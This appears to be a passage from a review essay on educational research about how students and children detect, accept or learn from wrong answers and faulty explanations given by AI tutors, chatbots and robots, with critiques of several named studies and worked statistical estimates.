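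The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. After wrong advice with an explanation, the best quarter of students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment still gave the right drug 15.5% of their points, compared with 6.6% for the weakest quarter. But explanations had lowered that share by 10.0 percentage points among the best students and only 2.6 among the weakest. The best students' knowledge kept them more accurate than the others, but their share could also fall further because it started higher.

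## Experiments in which the tutor is made to give wrong information

The experiments with medical students recorded what people decided while they could see an AI's advice, so the results couldn't show how a wrong explanation affects a learner's knowledge once the AI is gone. Other researchers have planted errors in some of a tutor's answers, then recorded how many of the errors learners noticed, how well learners did on problems and tests, or both.

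These experiments test the harm of bad tutoring directly, but they rarely isolate the effect of the explanation, because few include a group that sees wrong advice without one. The trial by Teng and colleagues had no such group, so it measured the combined harm of the wrong answer and its explanation. Kim and colleagues included one, as did Khanna and colleagues, but neither team tested participants afterwards without the AI.

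### Statistics learners with a bonus for catching errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, gave learners an unusually good chance of catching a tutor's mistakes. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and placed it in a learning site similar to Coursera's. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an article from Li's university, describes the set-up. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot, an online textbook or the web whenever they liked. On some topics, the chatbot made a factual error that the researchers had designed for that topic. Learners could report problems using a button under every response, and the researchers offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

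On average, learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. When they encountered errors, they got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

Some learners may have noticed an error but not reported it, because they were unsure or wanted to get on with the problem. The scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors learners noticed. If everyone who noticed an error then did as well as the error-free group, at about 63%, and everyone who missed it got the problem wrong, an average of 27.5% would mean that learners noticed about 44% of the errors. The true figure would be lower if some learners missed an error but solved the problem anyway. It could be higher only if learners often noticed an error and still couldn't find the right answer.

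We also can't tell much about discrimination (d') from the 15% figure without knowing the share of right answers that learners reported by mistake. If they reported 2% of right answers, d' would be about 1.0, meaning they were fairly good at telling wrong answers from right ones but seldom reported them. If they reported 10%, d' would be about 0.25, and their reports would have been only slightly better than random.

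The gap in scores may overstate the harm. Learners chose when to ask the chatbot, and those who asked about a problem may have been the ones who found it hardest. Li and colleagues call their setting quasi-experimental, meaning that not every comparison was randomized, and they used statistical methods meant to estimate cause and effect from such data. The scores also come from practice problems that learners solved with the chatbot available, so a learner who copied a wrong answer would lose the mark whether or not they remembered the error the next day. But Li and colleagues report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and lowered self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed at a task. Self-efficacy may fall because learners who follow a tutor's advice and keep failing blame themselves.

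Some learners said they checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who know too little to notice a conflict, and worse for learners whose misconceptions match the wrong answer. Others said they didn't check because they assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li told Stevens News that chatbots appear competent because they sound eloquent and confident. Participants who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

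Learners who didn't know a rule, a problem that never arose in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, could look it up in the textbook or on the web. But they had no reason to check unless they doubted the answer, and a fluent reply gave them little cause for doubt. Similarly, most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked on a source.

People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less statistics had larger drops in their scores when they met errors. The groups that reported less were not the ones whose scores fell most, which is another sign that reports are an imperfect measure of who was misled. Comparisons between such groups are uncertain, though, because the study had only 177 participants.

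Li suggests that teachers might wait to introduce a chatbot until students know the basics of a concept and are revising for a test. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), the same team then tested chatbots that express uncertainty or give shorter answers.

### Mathematics feedback with an error in every message

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict Li's. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and each learner worked on 12 mathematics problems in an adaptive tutoring system. One group received no feedback. The others received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages. The errors were "hallucinations", false statements that a language model presents as fact. Everyone answered the same test questions before and after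 the lessons.

| Feedback | Improvement between the tests | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | Clear | Learned more |
| Errors in half of the messages | Not clear | No clear difference |
| Errors in every message | Clear | Learned more, took longer and felt more confused |

Learners whose feedback always contained an error learned more than learners who got no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed something was wrong, spent longer on the feedback and thought about it more deeply. This explanation fits the finding that learners rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. It also fits D'Mello and colleagues' idea that confusion can make learners think harder. But the researchers didn't control how long learners spent on the feedback, so the experiment can't show that the extra time or thought produced the learning.

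A simpler possibility is that the messages with errors were still partly correct. A message might give the right method but contain one wrong sum, in which case even the group with errors in every message received a good deal of correct teaching.

The result for the middle group is harder to explain. If errors only did harm, learners who met an error every time should have done worst, but they didn't. One possible reason is that learners can more easily notice that a tutor is unreliable when it is always wrong. Suppose the novice from the earlier example, who sees a flaw in 30% of wrong explanations and mistakenly sees one in 5% of right ones, receives 12 messages.

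| | Messages that seem flawed, on average | Chance that at least two seem flawed |
|---|---|---|
| No message is wrong | 0.6 | 12% |
| Half are wrong | 2.1 | 66% |
| All are wrong | 3.6 | 91% |

Even a novice who judges this poorly would usually find enough flaws in the always-wrong tutor to stop trusting it. The novice wouldn't need to know which messages were wrong, because distrusting all of them would be correct. When half of the messages are wrong, distrusting everything means rejecting the correct half too, and the novice can't tell which half that is. Experiments in which children watch a robot make mistakes test the same kind of learning from a track record.

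Errors are even harder to spot when the tutor is usually right, because most of the messages that look flawed to this novice are actually correct. The results from the group that met an error every time are therefore a poor guide to how learners would do with a mostly accurate chatbot. With only about 63 learners in each group, the weak result in the middle group may also be due to chance.

Steinbach and colleagues found that learners with more prior knowledge, as measured by the first test, were better at recognising wrong feedback as inaccurate. They found no clear sign, however, that prior knowledge changed how the errors affected learning. A learner may notice an error without learning the correct method, or the reverse.

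In their extended abstract, the researchers report two opposite results for how useful learners found the feedback. They say that learners who saw errors every time rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups did, but also that usefulness ratings fell as errors increased. The second statement is probably correct, because it agrees with the accuracy ratings and the researchers use it to conclude that learners' impressions are a poor guide to how much they learn. Until the contradiction is resolved, the usefulness ratings are weak evidence.

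### Mathematics explanations with wrong answers

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) also found that planted errors did less damage than expected, in *Math Education with Large Language Models*. Participants practised high-school mathematics and then answered new but similar questions without help. An initial experiment with 1,200 people used only correct explanations. Some participants saw just the right answer to each practice problem, and others also saw a language model's explanation. Those who saw explanations did better on the test, and those who had tried each problem before reading the explanation gained the most. Participants adopted the strategies they were shown, and the explanations also made them feel that they had learned more.

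A follow-up experiment included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these explanations learned less than people who saw correct ones, but more than people who saw only the right answers.

This result is less surprising if the errors left the strategy intact. Suppose a tutor explains how to find the overall change when a shop cuts a price by 20% and then raises it by 20%. The tutor picks an example price of £100, cuts it to £80, then adds £18 instead of £16 and gets £98. The answer is wrong, but the learner has seen a method that will work on the next problem. If the tutor instead explains that the two changes cancel out because the percentages are equal, the learner picks up a false rule and will get similar problems wrong. Kumar and colleagues limit their conclusion to certain types of errors.

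### Right answers with wrong reasons

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the explanation, because they kept the advice correct and changed only the reasons given for it. They asked 160 adults in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, and then six new ones alone. Finally, they described each style in their own words.

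The AI, GPT-4o, named the right style every time. One group of 40 saw only its answers, one also saw correct explanations, and one saw the answers with wrong explanations. A wrong explanation might accompany the correct label "Art Nouveau" but describe features of another style. Those features were visible in the photograph, so looking at the building wouldn't expose the mistake, but participants could open a page describing the three styles.

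| | No AI | Answer only | Correct explanation | Wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with help | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards, alone | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
| Change from first test to last | −2.9 points | +13.8 points | +13.7 points | +11.2 points |
| Score for describing the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

In 2024, Spitzer and colleagues concluded that wrong explanations had made people worse at classifying buildings on their own. They based this on the difference between scores of 72.5% and 63.3% in the last test (p = 0.043), but correcting for their multiple comparisons raised the p-value to 0.085. In the results section of the 2025 journal version, they state that the data do not support the hypothesis, but they still describe the harm as a finding in the abstract.

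The changes between the tests weaken the case further. They imply that the group with correct explanations had scored about 59% before getting any help, compared with 52% for the group with wrong ones, which partly explains why it finished ahead. People who saw only the answers improved as much as people who saw correct explanations, and wrong explanations reduced the improvement by less than three points, which could easily be chance. Apparently, people learned to recognise the styles from the twelve correctly labelled photographs, whether the explanations were correct, wrong or absent.

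People did seem to absorb the wrong reasons. When they described the styles, they scored 7.8 points lower than people who had seen only the answers, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). Their scores were not reliably lower than those of the group with correct explanations or the group without AI. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. This is modest evidence that a learner can pick up a false explanation from a tutor whose answers were all correct. A test that marked only the answers would miss this, so a teacher would have to ask for reasons.

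The explanations also affected what people accepted. Since the advice was always right, accuracy with help is close to H, the share of right advice that people accept. Accuracy was 6.5 points lower with wrong explanations than with correct ones, a statistically significant difference. Some people may have rejected a right answer because they noticed that the reasons didn't fit the label. Wrong explanations made no clear difference compared with the answer alone, whereas the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment made people more likely to agree.

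The AI never named the wrong style, so the experiment can't show how wrong answers affect learners afterwards. Spitzer and colleagues cite a medical diagnosis experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people adopted an AI's pattern of errors and did worse at the task as a result.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments planted different errors, compared them with different alternatives and measured different things.

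| | What was wrong | Compared with | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A fact about the topic | A chatbot without errors | Solve practice problems with the chatbot at hand | Much lower scores |
| Steinbach and colleagues | Something in half or all of the messages | No feedback | Answer the same questions before and after | More learning when every message had an error |
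| Kumar and colleagues | Sums and final answers | The right answer alone | Answer new, similar questions | More learning, though less than with correct explanations |
| Spitzer and colleagues | The reasons only | The right answer alone | Classify new buildings and describe the styles | Similar accuracy, poorer descriptions |

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from the studies' different comparisons. Li and colleagues measured how much worse an error-prone chatbot is than an accurate one, while Steinbach and colleagues measured whether error-prone feedback is better than none. Both results can be true of the same tutor. For a school deciding whether to use an imperfect tutor, the more relevant comparison depends on what its pupils would otherwise have. Steinbach's is closer if they would have an exercise sheet with no feedback, and Li's is closer if they would have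 a teacher who is nearly always right.

The experiments also differed in whether learners were given the right answer. Spitzer's participants saw it every time. In Kumar's first experiment, the explanations came with the right answer. If the follow-up did the same, people could see that a faulty explanation ended in a different number, so they would have reason to look for a mistake. Li's learners had no such clue unless they looked up the answer.

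How easily learners could spot the errors probably mattered too. A single wrong fact in a fluent reply gives them fewer clues than an error in every message. Jake Hofman, one of Kumar's co-authors, described another experiment in which people researched cars using a search tool built on a language model. When the tool gave a wrong figure, people mostly didn't notice and often made wrong decisions as a result.

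Prior knowledge could explain some of the difference, but the evidence is mixed. Li's less knowledgeable participants lost more marks, but knowledge made no clear difference to learning in Steinbach's experiment. The tasks may explain these mixed results. Someone who already knows some statistics can solve a practice problem without using the chatbot's wrong fact, so they lose fewer marks even if they never notice the error.

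Steinbach's result is harder to generalise because the test questions were repeated. The group without feedback also saw them twice, so repetition alone can't explain why the group with constant errors learned more. But learners may have kept thinking about those questions during the lesson, and could have improved on them without being able to use the method elsewhere. Kumar's new questions were a better test of whether learners could apply the method more widely.

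Extra study time may also account for part of Steinbach's result, since learners with errors in every message spent longer on the task. In a lesson of fixed length, they would have got through fewer problems. More effort doesn't always help. Spitzer's participants found the task somewhat more demanding with wrong explanations than with correct ones, but they did no better.

The experiments provide no evidence that planted errors are harmless when they change a rule the learner needs and nothing else reveals them. Those are the conditions in which Li's learners did so badly, and they are common when a beginner studies alone with a chatbot. None of the four experiments establishes how long the effects last, and Steinbach and colleagues and Spitzer and colleagues both call for longer studies.

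### Examples that learners know are wrong

Teachers have long shown pupils faulty solutions and asked them to find the mistakes. Researchers call these solutions erroneous worked examples. In *Using Erroneous Examples to Improve Mathematics Learning with a Web-Based Tutoring System*, Adams and colleagues (2014) tested them with 208 middle-school pupils learning decimals. Some pupils had to find, explain and correct a fictional student's errors, while others solved similar problems and got feedback. The two groups did about equally well immediately afterwards, but a week later the pupils who had worked on errors did better. They were also better at judging whether their own test answers were right, a skill close to the one a learner needs with an unreliable tutor.

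Beginners don't always benefit from studying incorrect solutions. In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, Große and Renkl (2007) gave learners either correct solutions to probability problems or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Learners who knew a fair amount were better at applying what they had learned to unfamiliar problems after the mixture, while those who knew little did better with correct solutions only. Highlighting the errors helped the weaker learners, who otherwise had trouble finding them.

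A chatbot's wrong answer differs from these examples mainly in that nobody tells the learner it is wrong. A novice who sees a flaw in it can't be sure whether the mistake is the chatbot's or their own, whereas a novice given an erroneous example knows from the start that it contains a mistake and can put all their effort into finding it. Steinbach's learners may have ended up in a similar position once they realised that the feedback was repeatedly wrong. Most of Li's learners never did, because they had no reason to look for mistakes.

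## Studies of children's trust in machine explanations

Most participants in the experiments described so far were adults or university students, but many users of AI tutors are children. Children know less than adults about most school subjects, so they can check less of what a tutor tells them. Psychologists have long studied how children decide whom to believe when they can't check a claim, and some researchers now study how children decide whether to believe machines.

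### Choosing between two informants

Selective trust is a child's preference for one informant over another, based on cues such as past accuracy. In a typical experiment, a child hears two people name familiar objects. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. The experimenter then shows the child an unfamiliar object and asks which person the child would like to ask about it, to see where the child expects to find good information. Each person then gives the object a different made-up name, and the child shows whom they believe by choosing the name they think is right.

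*Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* reports that children as young as three prefer informants who have been accurate, but notes that young children may be judging the informant rather than the quality of the information. *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* likewise distinguishes children who rely on a general impression of an informant from those who reason about what the informant knows. A general impression doesn't help much with a tutor that is usually right, because the child needs to work out which of its answers are wrong.

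The method measures which of two informants a child prefers, so it doesn't show how often the child would accept right advice (H) or wrong advice (F) from either one. The child has to pick one even if they believe both or doubt both.

### Alexa against a peer or a teacher

Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested whether children aged four to six notice a poor explanation when it comes from a machine. They ran two experiments by video call, with 143 and 167 children. Each child said which voice assistant they knew most about out of Alexa, Siri and Google Home. The experimenter then used a picture to introduce a second informant, who was "a child like you" in the first experiment and a teacher at the child's school in the second.

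The children heard questions on five science topics. For example, they first said whom they would ask why it rains. The experimenter then read out an explanation from each informant. One was circular, only restating what the child already knew: "It rains because water falls from the sky and gets us wet." The other gave a cause: "It rains because the clouds fill with water and get too heavy." The assistant gave all the causal explanations for half of the children, and the other informant gave them for the rest. After each pair, the children said whose explanation they liked.

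| | Assistant or peer | Assistant or teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Whom most children would ask | The assistant | The assistant |
| Whose explanations most children chose | The assistant's | The assistant's |
| Effect of explanation quality on the first topic | None found | More children chose the teacher when the teacher gave causes |
| Effect of explanation quality over all five topics | More children chose the peer when the peer gave causes | More children chose each informant when that informant gave causes |
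| Who was better at answering science questions | The assistant | The assistant, but an even split when the teacher gave causes |

Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of an assistant's explanations, although they consider it when a person is speaking. The experiments can't support that contrast, because choosing the teacher always meant rejecting the assistant.

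Haber and colleagues separately analysed the children who chose each informant, which can make an effect of explanation quality appear among one set of children but not the other. In an invented example, 80 children hear the assistant give causes and 68 of them choose it, while another 80 hear the teacher give causes and 52 of them choose the assistant. Separate analyses would show a clear effect of quality among children who chose the teacher (12 against 28, p = 0.02) but none among those who chose the assistant (68 against 52, p = 0.17), although both comparisons describe the same shift of 16 children. Directly comparing the shares who chose the assistant, 85% against 65%, would show that quality mattered.

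The real results for the first topic of the second experiment look similar, with p below 0.01 for the teacher and 0.10 for the assistant. Children probably took some account of quality when choosing between an assistant and a teacher, although most still preferred the assistant.

That preference may be weak evidence of how persuasive machines are. The experimenter read every explanation aloud, so the children never heard an assistant speak, and the main difference between the sources was the name attached to the words. The assistant was also a product the children knew, while the teacher and the peer were only pictures. Haber and colleagues add that children may have guessed the study was about assistants and felt they should choose them.

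The circular explanations were also poor but not false, so a child who liked one had not accepted wrong advice. Many children couldn't explain their choices. In the first experiment, 56 of the 143 children mostly answered "I don't know" when the experimenter asked why they preferred an explanation.

### Detail as a sign of knowledge

Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, asked whether children value new information even when they can't tell if it is true. In their first study, 115 of 225 children aged 4 to 11 heard two puppets talk about invented things. One puppet said that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which must be true but, like any circular explanation, tells the child nothing new. The other said that "a dibleur is a bird", which is informative but could be false.

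Children preferred the informative puppet, and 98 of 114 said it was better at explaining things. They also turned to it later to learn the names of unfamiliar objects. The other 110 children heard the puppets talk about things the children already knew, and one puppet made plainly false claims, such as that a bird is a shoe. These children preferred the other puppet, which said nothing new.

In a second study, 159 children judged which of two speakers knew more. They chose a speaker who called dibleurs "birds with a very long yellow beak" over one who just called them birds. They even favoured the more detailed speaker when the other said that dibleurs were fruits. "Birds with eyes and a beak" impressed them less than "birds with a very long yellow beak", so length alone doesn't explain the preference. Children made the simpler judgements from the age of four and the subtler ones by about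 five.

Detail is an unreliable sign of accuracy, because each added detail is one more thing that could be wrong. For example, a dibleur can't be more likely to be a bird with a long yellow beak than to be a bird. Bernard and colleagues warn that language models may seem highly competent before anyone has checked their accuracy. The speakers in their study were puppets and drawings of children, not machines, but the results suggest that even four-year-olds treat detail as a sign of accuracy, the same shortcut that makes long explanations persuasive to adults.

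Children in these experiments could also compare two speakers, whereas a child using a chatbot usually sees one explanation at a time. Bernard and colleagues cite earlier work in which six-year-olds sometimes failed to recognise a circular explanation as weak when they heard it alone, but did better when they also heard an informative one.

### Recognising what a machine wrote

*Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether children can tell a machine's work from a person's. The researchers showed 37 children aged 6 to 10 short texts and pictures and asked whether each came from a teacher, Ms. Shelby, or an AI, SmartBot. The children also heard all the texts read in the same computer voice. Half the items came from each source, so guessing would give a score of 50%. The children scored 49% overall and 47%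 on the texts, while a comparison group of adults scored 59%.

Older children did no better than younger ones, and neither vocabulary nor abstract reasoning made a clear difference. Children who used more technology at home tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.52. But the sample was small, and the researchers made the items with older models.

These scores measure whether children recognise the source, not whether they spot mistakes. A text about the Moon can be accurate whether ChatGPT or a children's author wrote it, and a pupil using a tutor already knows that a machine is answering. In response to a separate question that is more relevant to tutoring, only 8 of the 37 children said that SmartBot always gives correct information, so most accepted that it could be wrong.

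### Pupils judging a robot's mathematics

In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues used a setting closer to a real lesson. In 2023 they took Pepper, a talking robot with a tablet on its chest, to an English primary school. The robot read out mathematics answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Of the model's 29 responses, 13 had something wrong with them, so the researchers didn't need to plant errors.

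The 77 pupils, in Years 3 to 5 (roughly ages 7 to 11), took part in groups of up to 20. For each of 20 questions, they wrote down their own answer, heard the robot's, and rated it on a row of five faces from wrong to correct. If the robot had made a mistake, it apologised and read out the right answer, and a researcher discussed it with the class.

Pupils recognised 72% of the wrong answers as wrong. The next table shows how much this depended on whether they had solved the question themselves. The figures come from counts in the paper's charts, with a rating of "correct" treated as acceptance. d' (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) are approximate.

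| | Accepted right answers (H) | Accepted wrong answers (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil had solved the question | 93% | 11% | 2.74 | −0.12 |
| Pupil had not solved it | 41% | 18% | 0.68 | +0.57 |

Pupils who could do a question judged the robot's answers to it accurately. Those who couldn't rated 64% of the wrong answers as wrong, but also 44% of the right ones. They were probably comparing the robot's answer with their own, and a pupil whose own answer is wrong will usually disagree with the robot whether it is right or wrong. They rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, though, so they weren't judging entirely by that comparison. Some may have followed the explanation or recognised the right answer when they heard it.

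Unlike the adults in Kim and colleagues' experiment, these pupils showed little sign of accepting whatever the robot told them. They had good reason to be careful, since they had committed to an answer first, they could see how their classmates reacted, and about half of the robot's responses contained a mistake, which it then admitted. A child alone with a chatbot often has none of these advantages. Current models also make far fewer mistakes in primary-school mathematics, so a pupil today would rarely see an error and would have less reason to look for one.

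The experiment also provides rare evidence on how children respond to a right answer with a wrong explanation. Four of the 13 faulty responses were of this kind, and a fifth had a partly correct answer, which Helal and colleagues appear to have grouped with the other four. Pupils rated these five as correct 44% of the time, compared with 77% for responses with nothing wrong. The partly correct answer can't account for the whole gap, because even if every pupil had rejected it, they would have accepted at most 59% of the right answers with wrong explanations.

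Children may therefore have noticed that the reasons were faulty, and some may have rejected a right answer because of them. But the questions also differed in difficulty, and no pupils saw the same answer with a correct explanation.

School year made almost no difference to how well pupils judged the robot.

| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated wrong answers as wrong | 72% | 73% | 72% |
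| Rated right answers as correct | 78% | 72% | 80% |

All the questions came from the Year 3 curriculum, so older pupils had little chance to use anything they had learned since. Helal and colleagues suggest testing each year group on its own curriculum.

### Children who stop trusting a machine

Children can be quicker than adults to give up on a machine that makes mistakes. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play an eight-round guessing game. In each round, the player saw an unfamiliar object and three possible names. A partner, either a robot or a woman on video, suggested one, and the player then chose. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. Players learned immediately whether each suggestion was right.

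After players had seen the partner make a mistake, the share of suggestions they accepted fell by 45 percentage points among six- and seven-year-olds and by 33 points among adults. Four- and five-year-olds didn't clearly differ from either group. In the last round, 11% to 25% of children and 32% to 46% of adults accepted the suggestion, depending on the version of the game.

Adults were not necessarily less sensible. Before the last round, the partner had been right four times out of seven, while a guess among three names would be right one time in three. Someone who thought the partner made occasional mistakes therefore had good reason to keep agreeing with it. Giving up on it was the better choice only for someone who realised it had changed. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that adults are slower to lose trust because they are used to people and technologies that are sometimes right and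 sometimes wrong.

The partner's reaction to its mistakes also affected children's trust. Older children were more willing to keep trusting a robot that apologised than a person who gave the same apology. A tutor that apologises for its errors might keep a child's trust without becoming more accurate. But this result was exploratory, and the robot suggested names without giving reasons. The game also revealed every error to players, so it shows that children can learn from a bad track record but didn't test whether they can find mistakes on their own.

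Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, gave children problems where they could spot an AI's mistakes themselves. In a game called AI Puzzlers, 21 children aged 6 to 11 worked out the rule that turned one pattern of coloured squares into another. They then watched GPT-4o try the same puzzle and could ask it to explain its solution. The researchers chose puzzles that need no school knowledge and that children found fairly easy. Even children who couldn't yet read fluently quickly saw when the AI's pattern was wrong.

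Much like adults checking a route drawn through a maze, these children knew what a right answer looked like and could see the error. *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It*, an article by members of the team for the children's media research organisation the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, adds that the explanations often didn't match the AI's solutions. It describes how the children first laughed and then tried to work out what had gone wrong. But the sessions were design workshops with adults present, and the children knew they were there to examine the AI. The researchers didn't measure how often children wrongly rejected a correct solution.

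Dangol and colleagues also describe earlier studies of children and chatbots. Children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily spotted ChatGPT's mistakes on those subjects. In another case, children believed a wrong answer to a multiplication problem because the steps looked logical. They could in principle have checked the steps that contained the error, so children may not use the relevant knowledge they have.

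Errors are harder to notice when the tutor leaves something out. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler, 2026) reports on 23 children aged 9 to 13 at a German school who used a spoken version of Google's Gemini to learn Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. Although the tutor could see each child's screen, it failed to address an existing error in 61.5% of the 603 responses where there was one. The figure was 15.7% in an earlier test, in which a researcher described each error clearly in a quiet room.

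Children can't reject a false statement that the tutor never made. By running their programs, they could see that something was wrong, but not which block to change. Before the lesson, they had watched a video explaining that the tutor could make mistakes, and their teacher had encouraged them to question the tutor. Even so, nine of the 23 said afterwards that they trusted its answers to always be correct.

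### Age and knowledge

The studies show roughly which abilities children have at which ages. Many of the ages below are those of the youngest children the researchers tested, so some abilities may appear earlier.

| Ability | Age |
|---|---|
| Preferring a person who has been accurate | From 3 |
| Preferring a true but empty statement to one they know is false | From 4 |
| Treating detail as a sign of knowledge | From 4, and more consistently by 5 |
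| Giving up on a robot after repeated errors they are told about | From 4, with a larger loss of trust at 6 to 7 than in adults |
| Seeing that an AI's puzzle solution is wrong | From 6 |
| Judging a robot's answers to mathematics questions they can solve | From about 7, with no clear change up to about 11 |

None of these studies found that children's general ability to spot wrong advice grows steadily with age. Haber and colleagues report that six-year-olds leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did, but the confidence intervals in their table are wide and consistent with no difference. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which older children were less likely to treat machines as human but more likely to trust information from them.

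Prior knowledge could explain much of what looks like an age effect. Suppose younger pupils can solve 40% of a set of questions and older pupils 80%, and that both groups judge answers exactly as Helal's pupils did, depending only on whether they solved the question.

| | Accept right answers (H) | Accept wrong answers (F) | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger pupils, who solve 40% | 62% | 15% | 1.3 |
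| Older pupils, who solve 80% | 83% | 12% | 2.1 |

Older pupils would seem much better at judging a tutor's answers, even though a younger pupil who could solve the same question would judge the answer just as well. If this is right, a ten-year-old starting fractions may need as much help checking a tutor's answers as a seven-year-old starting subtraction.

Knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Helal's pupils who solved a question may also have been more attentive or more confident, and the questions they solved were probably easier. Bernard's first study is better evidence that knowledge matters, because children of similar ages heard the same kinds of statement about things they either knew or didn't know. From the age of four, they were much less willing to rely on the informative speaker when they knew its claims were false. To separate the effects of age and knowledge in tutoring,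 researchers could teach a rule to a random half of the children at each age and see who notices when the tutor breaks it.

What children mean by trust may also change with age, which makes their ratings hard to compare. Ozturk and colleagues asked 115 learners aged 8 to 18 to design their own chatbots. Some younger learners built chatbots to give wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because they worked as intended. Older learners linked trust to openness about a chatbot's knowledge and certainty. A young child who calls a tutor trustworthy may therefore not mean that its answers are right. But only 15 of the learners were 14 or older, and the youngest used a different version of the software. Other researchers have studied 14- and 15-year-olds using ChatGPT in school, but did not compare them with younger children doing the same tasks.

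Very little of this research tests explanations from a language-model tutor. Haber and colleagues varied the quality of explanations, but the experimenter read them from a script. Helal's robot gave explanations from a language model, but their quality varied by accident, and the questions varied with it. Jacobs and colleagues studied a real tutor but did not compare better and worse explanations. None of these studies tested children on the same right and wrong answers from a language model, with and without reasons, so they cannot show whether the reasons help children judge the answers or only make them more willing to agree.

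## What students do with AI answers in class

In class, students choose what to ask an AI tutor, whether to read its explanation and what to do with its answer, whereas in an experiment researchers choose what advice a learner sees and when. Chat logs record many of the students' choices on work they would have had to do anyway.

Classroom studies can rarely show what effect a chatbot's explanations have. Language models explain their answers by default, so there is usually no comparable group that got only the answers. Researchers also don't control how often the chatbot is wrong, and have to search the logs for its mistakes afterwards.

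### Quiz conversations with ChatGPT

Zheng and colleagues analysed 315 conversations in which students at a US university used ChatGPT for quiz questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. The 182 students normally worked through problems with other students, but for half an hour in autumn 2023 they used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, instead.

In 20.6% of the conversations, the student followed correct advice and got the right answer. In 20.9%, the student followed correct advice but still got the answer wrong, and in 14.6%, ignored correct advice and got it wrong. Students followed wrong advice and got the answer wrong in only 4.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely on the AI too much.

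But ChatGPT made a mistake in only 56 conversations, so students had few chances to follow wrong advice. The table regroups the published counts by whether ChatGPT was right.

| ChatGPT's response | Conversations | Student followed it | Right final answer if followed | Right final answer if not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and addressed the student's question | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 of 131 (50%) | 35 of 81 (43%) |
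| Right, but didn't address the question | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 of 2 | 6 of 45 (13%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 of 30 (57%) | 9 of 26 (35%) |

Students followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice that addressed their question. Their d', which measures how well they distinguished the two, was only about the size of its standard error (roughly 0.2), so they may not have been able to tell right advice from wrong at all. Students ignored right advice and failed in 22% of the conversations where it was available, and followed wrong advice and failed in 23% of those where ChatGPT was wrong.

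In the last row, students who followed wrong advice got the right answer slightly more often than students who followed right advice. That could be chance, or it may come from how the researchers defined a wrong response. They counted ChatGPT as wrong if it made a mistake anywhere in the conversation, so a student could have followed a correct message in a conversation that also contained an error.

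The language model GPT-4o did most of the labelling. It agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time in a check of fewer than 30 conversations. Because wrong responses were rare, even a small rate of labelling errors matters. If GPT-4o mislabelled 10% of right responses as wrong and 10% of wrong ones as right, about half of the 56 conversations labelled "wrong" would have contained right advice. Students would then appear worse at telling right advice from wrong than they were.

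The conversations also show that a good explanation may not be enough. One student asked how heat relates to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature. The student divided by 20, apparently the temperature in degrees Celsius, instead of 293, the equivalent in kelvin. Zheng and colleagues give this as an example of following right advice to a wrong answer, but in their note on it they say the student did not follow the advice. It is hard to say what counts as following an explanation when the student understands only part of it.

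### Copied code and corrected mistakes

In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) logged both the chat messages and the code edits of 79 college students building a to-do app in a web programming course. They used these records to classify how actively students asked for help and how actively they used the replies. A student who pasted the task's instructions into the chat and then pasted the chatbot's code into the app was passive in both respects. This pattern, the most reliant, accounted for 44% of the interactions.

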